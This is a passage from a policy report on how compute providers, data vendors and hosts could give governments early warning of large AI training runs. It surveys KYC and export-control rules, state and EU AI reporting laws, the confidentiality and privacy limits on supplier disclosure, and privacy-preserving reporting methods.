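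The rule would cover only data that a vendor makes as a service to a customer's specification. Dagher limited it this way because the Act exempts "informational materials" and because a ban on selling published datasets might violate constitutional free speech protections. The limit makes the plan easier to defend in court but also easier to avoid. If Chinese developers mainly buy standard packages, a vendor could argue that it didn't make them to any customer's specification.

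Dagher responds to the objection that files are easy to smuggle by arguing that vendors have only a handful of well-known customers, who are far easier to check than the millions of people who use a chatbot. Rewards for whistleblowers would help, since each large vendor has tens of thousands of contractors. Smuggling would continue, but buyers would pay more, and the United States has kept its chip controls despite smuggling. Data consultant Sean Cai, who raised a different objection with Forbes, expects restrictions to damage American open-source work because only the two or three richest developers could afford to build their own networks of experts.

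UniPat AI, a Chinese vendor, was less than a year old when investors were reported to be valuing it at $2.5 billion, so a ban might mostly move the business to Chinese firms. American vendors would then stop receiving requests like Tencent's, and the United States would lose a source on what Chinese developers are trying to build. Hovde's suggestion that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau monitor the vendors would keep that source open. According to King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, Representative Michael McCaul has proposed a middle course in which vendors could keep selling to Chinese companies that the Pentagon has linked to the military, but would lose their US government contracts.

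### When a host can try the model

A firm that sells a developer's finished model can learn what the model can do by using it. Amazon, for example, sells Anthropic's Claude models. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models about a week after their release because the US government had imposed export controls on them. Mike Masnick wrote on the technology blog Techdirt that a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, had triggered the controls, and that Amazon had tipped off the government.

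Amazon's records of chips and electricity would not have revealed a jailbreak. Somebody had to question the model and read its answers, which paying customers could also do once Fable 5 was on sale. The resulting tip was far more specific than anything a landlord or data vendor could have offered, and the government acted on it quickly, but it came too late to be an early warning. A host could give such a warning sooner only if the developer let it test the model before launch.

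## Rules on identifying customers and reporting training runs

Amazon does not appear to have had any duty to tell the government about the jailbreak. As of December 2026, a compute provider that rents out chips in the United States to an American developer has to avoid dealing with people and companies on government sanctions lists, as every American business does. It has no federal duty to find out who controls the customer or to report a training run of any size. The US government drafted rules for both duties between 2021 and 2024 but never finalized them. The rules it has written since are stricter but have the narrower purpose of limiting Chinese companies' use of American chips.

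### The orders of 2021 and 2023

Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, told the Commerce Department to write regulations requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers briefly and left before investigators could trace them. Cloud companies had no new duties until those regulations existed. Commerce asked for comments in September 2021 but published no draft for more than two years.

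Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any current or planned training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the model's weights, and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order worked quickly because it used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry.

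The order also required anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. Compute providers could have to report their machines in the United States, whoever the customer was. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were connected by links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 50,000 H100s counting 8-bit operations or 100,000 counting 16-bit ones, and the order did not specify which to count. A developer could have had to report a training run while its provider had no cluster to report, because 20,000 H100s at 35% utilisation can perform 10²⁶ 8-bit operations, the reporting threshold for models, in about three months.

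In September 2024 Commerce proposed turning these reports into a quarterly routine. It expected at most about 15 companies to be affected.

### The 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers

Biden's order also directed the Commerce Department to extend the 2021 scheme to AI. The department published a draft rule to implement both orders on 29 January 2024.

The part of the draft that came from the 2021 order would have required every American provider of rented computing to run a customer identification programme and to make its foreign resellers do the same. For each foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect a name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account. It would also have had to identify the beneficial owners and certify its programme to Commerce every year. A provider cannot tell which customers are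 foreign without checking, so in practice it would have had to question all of them. Egan and Heim had wanted full checks only on the few customers near a compute threshold, while the draft covered even someone renting a single server.

The part that came from Biden's order would have required a provider to file a report within 15 days after a foreign customer made a deal that could lead to the training of a large AI model with abilities useful in cyberattacks, or after the provider learned of such a deal. The report would have given the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, the type of chip, and the customer's security practices. A provider could have taken the chip type and dates from the reservation and calculated the operations, within the wide margins that compute accounting allows, but it would have had to ask the customer about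 security.

The draft set no numerical threshold for what counted as a large model. Commerce intended to publish technical conditions later and revise them as the field advanced, so readers in 2024 could not tell whether renting 4,000 H100s would count.

This was the most useful rule for early warning that the US government had drafted. It would have given officials the size and start date of a training run from someone other than the developer, possibly before the run began. However, it covered only foreign customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, and under Biden's order they reported on themselves. A provider's figures are most valuable as a check on what a developer has reported, but the government would seldom have had both for the same run, since developers would have reported American runs and providers foreign ones.

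### California's vetoed bill

California came closer to a customer check that included American developers. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, mostly set safety duties for developers, but one section applied to anyone operating a cluster capable of 10²⁰ or more operations a second. When a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment method and purpose, and assess whether it meant to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep the records for seven years and have the technical means to shut down the customer's work promptly.

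The operator would not have had to report anything unprompted. California's attorney general could have requested the records, but would first have needed a reason.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Hooker makes a similar argument against compute thresholds. Newsom's objection had little to do with whether cloud companies should identify their customers, but California's next AI safety bill, in 2025, left out the customer check.

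### What survived the repeal

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, hours after returning to office. This ended the duty to report training runs and clusters, and left the proposal for quarterly reports without the order it was meant to implement.

Commerce's January 2024 proposal would require cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report their training runs. Trump's 2021 order, which supports the identification requirement, still stands, but the order behind the reporting requirement has been revoked. Commerce appears to have finalised neither requirement since the comment period closed in April 2024, and providers do not have to comply with a proposed rule.

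Late in the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain closed models. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

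### Screening as a condition of buying chips

Customer checks returned in 2026 as conditions on export licences. In 2024 the bureau had offered overseas data-centre operators a way to receive American chips without a separate licence for each shipment, and Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give the bureau detailed information about their customers.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* eased the review of applications to sell H200-class chips, one step up from the H100, to buyers in China and Macau. Officials previously presumed they would refuse these applications. They now review them case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions, several of which concern remote users of the chips.

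The exporter has to send the bureau a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and a list of the intended remote users who are in, or whose ultimate parent company is in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that nobody will pass on the weights of models trained on them to users the application did not disclose, unless the bureau agrees.

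The rule gives the US government a list of a Chinese cloud company's AI tenants, large and small, before the chips leave the country, which is more than it knows about the tenants of an American one. But the list only records intentions at one point in time, the rule sets no schedule for updating it, and the names come from a buyer who wants the application to succeed. The list also doesn't cover the size or timing of training runs. The bureau expected about 100 extra applications a year.

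### The gap that renting left

A Chinese company that could not import chips could still rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that export rules did not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud. The bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014.

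Meanwhile, the rules on buying chips grew much tighter. Since November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the recipient is elsewhere, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated this in guidance on 31 May. So an exporter needed a licence to sell a rack of chips to a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary, but the subsidiary could lease time on the same rack from a Malaysian company. The guidance also let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using the chips they had but, as Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out, did not define "bona fide".

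The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give the Commerce Department power over remote access to controlled technology, similar to its power over shipments. The House passed one version in 2024 and another in January 2026, the second by 369 to 22. The Senate appears not to have passed either.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Commerce acted without the bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, meaning that it applies at once while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. (Official documents now use "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the term.)

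Under the rule, anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them from another country or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, because it depends on where the customer is based. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly described the restrictions as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

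"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to ask. An operator therefore cannot protect itself by choosing not to find out who its tenants are.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 that is

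1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 with 8-bit numbers, or 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 with 16-bit numbers.

The two results agree, so the unit avoids the factor of two that the choice of number format introduces into FLOP estimates. Reaching 12,000,000 takes about 760 H100s, rated at 15,800 each, or a little over 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, rated at about 36,000 each.

| Cluster | TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
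| 760 H100s | 12 million | 1 |
| Yearly amount per buyer that the 2025 framework treated as low-risk | 26.9 million | 2.2 |
| 2,048 H800s, on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 | 32 million | 2.7 |
| 4,000 H100s | 63 million | 5 |
| 100,000 H100s, as in xAI's first Colossus cluster | 1.6 billion | 130 |
| Colossus 2 in November 2026 (1.5 million H100-equivalents) | 24 billion | 2,000 |

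The low-risk figure, from Faegre Drinker (2025), shows how much stricter the new threshold is. The new threshold is tiny by frontier standards. At 35% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and need six years to reach 10²⁶. They could still do useful work, since DeepSeek reported that V3's final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 760 chips of the same speed could supply in five months.

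Suppose an operator in Japan rents 600 H100s to a Chinese developer. This is below the threshold of 12 million, so the operator needs no licence for this. If the developer rents 200 more, the total passes the threshold and the operator needs a licence, even if it legally imported the chips for other customers a year earlier, because the rule treats the change of use as a new transaction. The rule also adds together chips in separate buildings if the sites are networked to work as one, but not chips that the same customer rents from unconnected operators.

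It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all customers based in listed countries combined. Wiley's alert describes it as computing supplied to "an entity" based in a listed country, while Morrison Foerster writes of supply to such companies in the plural. Until the bureau clarifies this, the cautious course for an operator with three Chinese tenants of 300 H100s each is to add them together.

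Operators that were already above the threshold when the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements could be challenged.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what an online shop or social network shows each user. To use this exemption, an operator has to know what its tenant is running, which is again the problem of workload classification. Companies train recommender systems too, on the same chips as other AI models, so an operator can't identify them from the training rhythm alone. Most operators will presumably rely on the tenant's declaration.

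The rule's operative requirement is the licence. Identifying end users is a consequence of the rule more than its content, although some news coverage has called it an end-user identification rule. V³ Aware's *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers*, for example, reported that overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify their end users. According to the rule's summary, data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers to comply, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed countries. In KYC terms this is the search for a beneficial owner, with the same difficulties over holding companies and closed registers. Neither the summary nor Morrison Foerster's account describes any duty to send the government a list of users or to report what they train.

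Officials will still learn some customers' names, because an operator applying for a licence has to explain whom it wants to serve, and the bureau will judge each application individually. They will hear that a Chinese company wants more than 760 H100s before it gets them. But an operator that turns a customer away doesn't need to apply, so the bureau may hear nothing about the customers operators found most suspicious.

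A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. If an American provider builds in Malaysia, these reports will therefore record the chips' arrival, but not what they are for.

### What a compute provider must do now

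The duties depend on where the chips are and where the customer is based.

| Situation in December 2026 | What the provider must do | What the US government learns |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the United States, American customer | Check government lists | Nothing, unless there is a match |
| Chips in the United States, Chinese customer | Check government lists; the November rule is aimed at data centres abroad | Nothing, unless there is a match |
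| Chips abroad, customers from listed countries using 12 million TPP or less | Investigate who owns the customers, and track the total | Nothing about the customers under the remote-access control |
| Chips abroad, same customers using more | Obtain a licence, or stop | Who the customer is, from the application |
| H200-class chips sold to a cloud company in China | Describe its KYC procedures and name certain remote users | The names, once, from the exporter |

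The oddest case is in the second row, where an American provider may rent to a Chinese developer from a data centre in Texas on easier terms than an operator in Tokyo can from Japan. The 2024 proposal would have covered that customer. But the United States has other powers over data centres on its own territory, including subpoenas, so the gap may matter less than it appears to.

### Nvidia's limit

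Chip makers also set rules. Nvidia has reportedly limited how much business its cloud customers may do with Chinese companies, and providers have tightened their checks in response. Such a limit can work quickly because good chips are scarce, and a provider that loses its place in Nvidia's queue may go out of business. Nvidia can stop selling to a provider in any country without first proving a breach in court.

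A private limit is a weak source of warning. Providers would pass what they learn about their customers to Nvidia, if to anyone, and Nvidia has no general duty to pass it on. Nvidia also has a financial conflict of interest, since Chinese demand for rented chips is demand for its products. Its dealings with Megaspeed do not suggest that a seller's own checks will usually catch problems before the government's do.

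### Laws that make developers report on themselves

Every rule now in force that applies to compute providers is an export control, meant to keep computing power away from certain foreign companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as a way to stop companies getting around restrictions through data centres in third countries. None of these rules would provide warning that an American developer was about to produce a much more capable model. The laws that might provide that warning put the duty on the developer.

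The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring advance notice of a training run. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their compute long in advance, so the notice is often due before training ends and sometimes before it begins. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of such models since August 2026.

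The threshold is now low. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 35% utilisation passes 10²⁵ operations in about 40 hours, so a notice shows that a company is training a serious model but not whether the model is exceptional. The Act also requires technical documentation that includes the compute used, which would be more informative, but the Commission gets this documentation on request. The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so a developer that keeps a model for its own use can argue that it does not have to give notice.

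California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it, and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing their safety framework.

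A less noticed clause, which matters more for early warning, requires large developers to regularly send the same office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. A company that has built a dangerous model but not released it is therefore supposed to tell an official about the danger. However, the summaries are confidential, and the developer decides what its assessment concludes. The law does not require developers to report that they have started a training run, even though starting one is enough to bring a developer under the law.

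As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The federal government opposes both state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

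Neither state law imposes any requirements on the companies that supply the developer. If a developer's summary to California left out its most capable internal model, the office would have no provider records to check it against. SB 1047 would at least have required the provider to keep records.

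## What confidentiality allows a supplier to disclose

Suppose engineers at a compute provider notice that an American developer is using far more chips for one training run than for any earlier one. No law in force requires the provider to report this to the US government, so its managers would have to decide whether they may do so voluntarily. A manager at a data vendor who receives a large order for practice tasks in breaking into computer networks faces the same question. Neither customer appears to have done anything illegal, which weakens the supplier's position because most legal protection for people who disclose secrets covers only reports of wrongdoing.

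### What the contracts forbid

Contracts between developers and compute providers are normally secret, but CoreWeave, a listed company, filed two of its own in 2025 with some passages removed. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI treats what CoreWeave learns "through inspection or observation" as confidential if the circumstances should make that clear. An estimate of a training run's size from power readings would therefore probably be confidential, even if OpenAI had told CoreWeave nothing.

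The contract also allows CoreWeave to compile statistics only about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates and capacity utilisation, and they must not be detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's confidential information. CoreWeave may well have the capacity utilisation figure, which is one of the inputs to compute accounting. But a classifier that sorted OpenAI's jobs into training and inference would have little to do with CoreWeave's performance, so building one would probably breach the contract even if CoreWeave never shared the results.

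CoreWeave may disclose confidential information when a court or a competent government body orders it to, or when a law or regulation requires it. It must then try to notify OpenAI in time for OpenAI to contest the demand, and hand over only what its lawyers think the law requires. A voluntary warning to the Commerce Department fits neither exception. The contract caps most damages that one side can claim from the other, but not damages for a breach of confidentiality.

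*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al.) describes billing records and basic technical data as non-confidential, in the sense that they do not expose the customer's code or data. But much of the same information is legally confidential under OpenAI's contract, so a provider that is technically able to estimate a run's size may still have promised not to.

CoreWeave negotiated looser terms with Meta. Their *Master Services Agreement* lets CoreWeave monitor how Meta uses the service, compile statistics on that use, and use them for any internal purpose as long as they do not identify Meta. CoreWeave may also give information to a government without a court order to deal with fraud or security problems, though a large training run is neither. But it has promised not to confirm or comment on any information about Meta, "public or otherwise", so it could not confirm an accurate story to a journalist.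 CoreWeave accepted very different monitoring terms from two customers, so these clauses would probably be negotiable if a government wanted providers to measure large runs.

Cloud companies' standard published terms for ordinary customers allow more disclosure. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises not to disclose a customer's "content" to any government or third party unless the law or a binding order requires it. Content means the software and data that the customer uploads and the results it computes, so it does not include the number of chips the customer rents. A separate privacy notice covers account information, including billing details. The agreement's only confidentiality clause applies to the customer, who must keep Amazon's secrets for five years after the contract ends.

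Google Cloud defines confidential information as what one party discloses to the other, and excludes what the recipient develops independently. Google could argue that usage figures it measured itself fall outside the definition, but a customer would reply that Google could measure them only because of the contract. Another clause bars Google from making public statements about a customer's use of the service without consent, so Google's argument would support only private disclosure. Microsoft has less room for such an argument, because *Understand data lifecycle*, its guide for customers, commits the company to sharing data only when the customer authorises it or the law requires it.

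A frontier developer would not accept standard terms for a contract worth billions, so these gaps matter mainly for smaller and newer customers, whom providers know least about. Big data vendors' contracts are harder to find because firms such as Mercor and Surge AI are private and do not have to file them. These vendors tend to call the customer only "the client", which suggests that the terms are strict. A contractor has usually promised the vendor confidentiality, and the vendor has made its own promise to the developer, so a contractor who describes a task can breach an agreement without knowing whose secret it was.

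Breaking a contract is not a crime, so a supplier could decide that a warning was worth a lawsuit. Courts also sometimes refuse to enforce a promise of secrecy that would conceal a crime. American banks have a safe harbour that protects them from being sued for reporting a customer, but compute providers and data vendors have no general equivalent.

### Trade secrets

A developer could also sue under trade-secret law, which protects commercially valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The size and timing of an unannounced training run might qualify, and grading rules that a developer paid experts to write almost certainly would.

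The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners of trade secrets sue in federal court. Its immunity clause, now in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, protects individuals from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

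The engineers who noticed the large run would fail the last of those conditions, because training a very large model without announcing it is legal in the United States. The immunity would probably cover them if they suspected instead that the customer was secretly a company on the Entity List or had lied on an export form. The immunity is therefore more useful for export enforcement than for early warning.

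The provider itself may not qualify even when it suspects a crime, because the clause protects "an individual". The Supreme Court decided in 2012 that the same word in a different statute meant only human beings. The immunity also covers only trade-secret law, so a developer could still sue for breach of contract. It does not excuse unlawful access, such as an engineer breaking into a customer's files to confirm a suspicion.

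Courts have given suppliers little guidance. According to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*, a federal court in Pennsylvania first granted immunity under the Act in March 2018, to a dismissed manager who had passed company documents to her lawyer during a discrimination case. She had acted under a court order, which made her case much easier than that of an engineer who contacts an official on their own initiative.

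Warning a foreign government is riskier. The immunity covers disclosures to American officials but not foreign ones, so it would not protect someone who told Britain's AI Security Institute about an American developer's run. Ordinary criminal theft of trade secrets requires an intent to benefit someone economically at the owner's expense, which a person giving a warning would normally lack. Economic espionage requires only that the person intends or knows that taking or passing on the secret without authorisation will benefit a foreign government. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, and an organisation faces a fine of up to $10 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is greater. A prosecution over a safety warning to an ally seems unlikely, but a company's lawyers would notice the risk.

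### Why telling the government is harder than telling a newspaper

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies may reveal about the people whose communications and data they handle. It covers firms that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. This appears to include cloud companies that rent out chips, though one with a single customer might argue that it does not serve the public. The act does not cover data vendors, power companies or chip makers in those roles.

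The act treats content and records differently. Content is what the customer stores or sends, such as training data, code and model weights. A provider that processes it on the customer's behalf generally may not reveal it to anyone without consent or a warrant. Records are other information about the customer, such as its name, payments and hours of use. The provider may give these to "any person other than a governmental entity", but needs a specific exception to give them to a governmental entity.

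This act would therefore let a provider tell a newspaper or a research institute how many chips OpenAI used in May, but not volunteer the same figure to the Commerce Department. When Congress passed the act in 1986, the courts gave little constitutional protection to records that people left with a company, and Congress did not want officials to obtain those records simply by asking. The act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local body in the United States, so it does not stop a provider from sending records to the European Commission, though the contract and trade-secret law might.

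Two exceptions come closest to allowing early warnings. A provider may disclose records if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it to act without delay. Evidence that someone was using a model to prepare an attack could meet that test, but a large training run with unknown results could not. A provider may also disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property, for example when a customer has paid with stolen credit cards.

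Officials can demand records under the act, but mainly for investigations. They can use a subpoena to get basic details such as the customer's name, means of payment, and length and type of service. For more detailed usage records, they usually need a court order. To get one, they must show specific facts that make the records relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation, which would be difficult without a suspected crime.

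The 1986 act could even obstruct a reporting rule, because its exceptions do not cover reports that an agency requires by regulation. Commerce's 2024 proposal to make providers report foreign customers' training runs rested on emergency powers that let the president demand information about foreign transactions, and a court might have had to decide which law prevailed. Those powers would not have supported a duty covering American customers. The safest way to create such a duty would be for Congress to write it, and an exception to the 1986 act, into a statute.

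The act also lets a provider disclose records with the customer's consent, and the same consent would remove the contract and trade-secret objections. A single clause in a rental contract could therefore make it lawful for the provider to report certain figures to a named agency.

A provider has more freedom to disclose facts about its own property, such as how many chips it owns, where they are and how much power they can draw. These are not customer records, so the provider can publish them unless they reveal something about a customer. Biden's order asked cluster owners for this kind of information. Amazon's tip about the jailbreak may not have been covered by the confidentiality restriction for a similar reason, if it was based on how the model responded to questions and not on Anthropic's use of Amazon's computers.

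### When usage records identify people

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds a condition if the records identify individuals. It protects people, not companies, so it doesn't cover a statement that a developer used 40,000 chips in May. Raw usage logs, however, often contain details that can identify people. According to Microsoft, the data its services generate includes unique machine-generated numbers that can be linked to users. Google Cloud's *Cloud Privacy Notice* lists internet addresses, device identifiers and billing contacts among the personal information Google collects while running the service.

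Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to use or share personal data. CoreWeave's *Privacy Policy* lists contractual necessity among its grounds, along with legitimate interests where people's own interests don't outweigh them. The GDPR's preamble treats reporting a possible crime or threat to public security to the competent authority as a legitimate interest, but not where a binding duty of secrecy forbids it. If a provider has agreed to a confidentiality clause, its contract therefore probably still determines what it may report. An American reporting duty would not by itself justify disclosing records in Europe, because the "legal obligation" ground covers only obligations under EU or member-state law.

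A provider can avoid most restrictions on sharing personal information by deleting names and identifiers before warning officials, who don't need to know which engineer started a training run to know its size. Google's notice allows it to share personal information where reasonably necessary to protect the public from harm, but only "as required or permitted by law", so whether it can share the information still depends on other laws.

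Under the notice, Google keeps most of these records for up to 180 days and payment records for at least five years. An official who learned of a training run a year after it ended would probably find the invoices but not the detailed logs, unless Google had a reason to keep the logs longer.

### Rivals and investors

A provider that suspects structuring would want to ask its competitors whether the same customer is renting from them. American competition law allows some exchanges of information between rivals, but courts consider whether an exchange is likely to weaken competition. Current prices, spare capacity and the needs of named customers are among the most sensitive subjects, and a useful exchange between compute providers would cover much the same information.

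American competition authorities once advised health-care providers that an information exchange was normally safe if a third party ran it, the data was more than three months old, at least five firms contributed to each figure, and no firm accounted for more than 25% of any figure. Many other industries adopted this rule of thumb, but the authorities withdrew it in 2023. Compute providers would have struggled to meet it anyway. With five contributors, the average share would be 20%, so a firm only a little larger than average would exceed the limit, and a three-month training run would be over before any data about it could be shared.

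Private set intersection would reduce the risk because it reveals only the customers that two providers share. Congress could reduce it further with an explicit exemption, like the one it passed in 2015 for companies that exchange technical information about cyberattacks.

Securities law also limits trading on what a supplier knows about its customers. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld the theory that a person commits fraud by trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, even if that person does not work for the company whose shares are involved. The defendant was a lawyer who had bought shares in a company that his firm's client planned to take over. An employee of a compute provider could be in the same position if they sold a listed customer's shares after learning that it had abandoned a large run. Passing the information to a friend who trades on it carries similar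 risk.

The law does not prevent a supplier from reporting confidentially to a regulator. But a listed supplier that wants to warn the public must be careful about selective disclosure, because American rules forbid listed companies from giving important unpublished information to favoured investors. A public announcement avoids that problem but conflicts with the confidentiality clause.

### Staff and contractors

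A supplier's employees sometimes have protection that the supplier lacks. However, most whistleblower laws protect them only if they report a breach of law, and the AI laws that go further mainly cover developers' own staff.

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The act does not cover a CoreWeave technician or a Mercor contractor. It very likely does not cover a Google Cloud engineer who maintains rented chips either, because although Google is a frontier developer, assessing safety is not that engineer's job.

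An older section of California's labour code protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law to a government agency. The offender need not be the employer, so a technician in California who believed that a customer had broken SB 53 might be able to use it. But a technician who had seen only a large training run would have no breach to report, and the section does not cover most of the people who write training data, because they are independent contractors.

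European law covers more people. The EU's whistleblower directive protects those who learn of a breach of certain EU laws through their work, including self-employed people and those who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Since August 2026 those laws have included the AI Act. People who break a confidentiality agreement to report a breach are not liable if they have reasonable grounds to think the report is necessary to reveal it. A worker at a European data centre could therefore report a suspicion that a developer had passed 10²⁵ operations without notifying the Commission, though a supplier's staff would rarely know whether the developer had sent its notice. It is doubtful that the directive would protect an American contractor working for an American vendor, since national laws in Europe supply most of the protection.

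US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. As introduced, the bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report AI-related breaches of federal law or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The second category matters most for early warning because the danger need not be illegal. To qualify under it, a supplier's engineer would need evidence of a specific danger, which the size of a training run does not provide.

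Until then, the trade-secret immunity is one of the few American protections that clearly covers contractors. The law requires employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, and for this purpose it counts contractors and consultants as employees. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover extra damages or legal fees if it later sues the person who signed. Data vendors have tens of thousands of contractors, so more people could learn about their rights from this clause than from any training course.

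Staff can also report to the Securities and Exchange Commission if they think a company has misled its investors. The commission's rules forbid anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop an individual from reporting a possible securities violation. This rule could help a supplier's employee who knows that a listed developer's public statements about its computing power are false, but not one who knows only that they are incomplete.

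### Ways to disclose less

A supplier can make a disclosure less harmful by reporting only what officials need. The simplest version is a threshold-only report, in which a provider tells an agency that a customer has passed a set amount of compute without giving the number of chips, the dates or the hardware. If the report leaked, the customer's competitors would learn little from it.

Such a report needs to allow "possibly" as well as yes and no. Compute estimates for the same cluster can differ by a factor of eight, so a provider might not be able to say with confidence whether a customer had passed a 10²⁶ threshold. For a company like OpenAI, a yes would also be almost useless. It would be more useful to ask whether the customer's largest job was at least three times as large as any it had run there before, which the provider could answer without revealing the size of either job.

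A threshold report that names the customer is still a record about the customer, so the 1986 act would still stop a provider from volunteering it to the US government. But a developer is more likely to consent to a short report, and Congress would have less to argue about if it wanted to require one.

Aggregate figures don't name customers, but they protect confidentiality only if no single customer dominates the total. If CoreWeave, which earned 72% of its 2025 revenue from one customer, announced that its customers had 100,000 chips in training, a reader could guess that about 72,000 were being used by that customer. Combining several providers' figures protects customers better, but the providers must trust whoever adds them up.

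They can do the addition without revealing their own numbers. Suppose three providers have 40,000, 70,000 and 90,000 chips in large training runs. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of the two adds to its figure and the other subtracts. If the first and second choose 13,000, the first and third 28,000, and the second and third 5,000, they publish

first: 40,000 + 13,000 + 28,000 = 81,000
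second: 70,000 − 13,000 + 5,000 = 62,000
third: 90,000 − 28,000 − 5,000 = 57,000

The published figures add up to 200,000, the true total, because each random number is added once and subtracted once. None of the three figures reveals its provider's real number, though in practice the random numbers would have to be much larger than the real ones. Two providers acting together could still work out the third's real number by subtracting their own from the total, so the method needs more participants to give much protection. The method also cannot detect a provider that enters a false number.

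A total like this could show that large-scale training had doubled in six months, but not who was responsible.

With confidential computing, the developer makes the disclosure itself. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When a job starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with that key. An agency can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records to confirm that a particular program ran, without seeing the data. If the program counts a job's operations, the developer could prove that a run had stayed below 10²⁷ operations and reveal nothing else. Because the developer chooses to send the proof, the provider breaks no promise and the 1986 act is not an obstacle.

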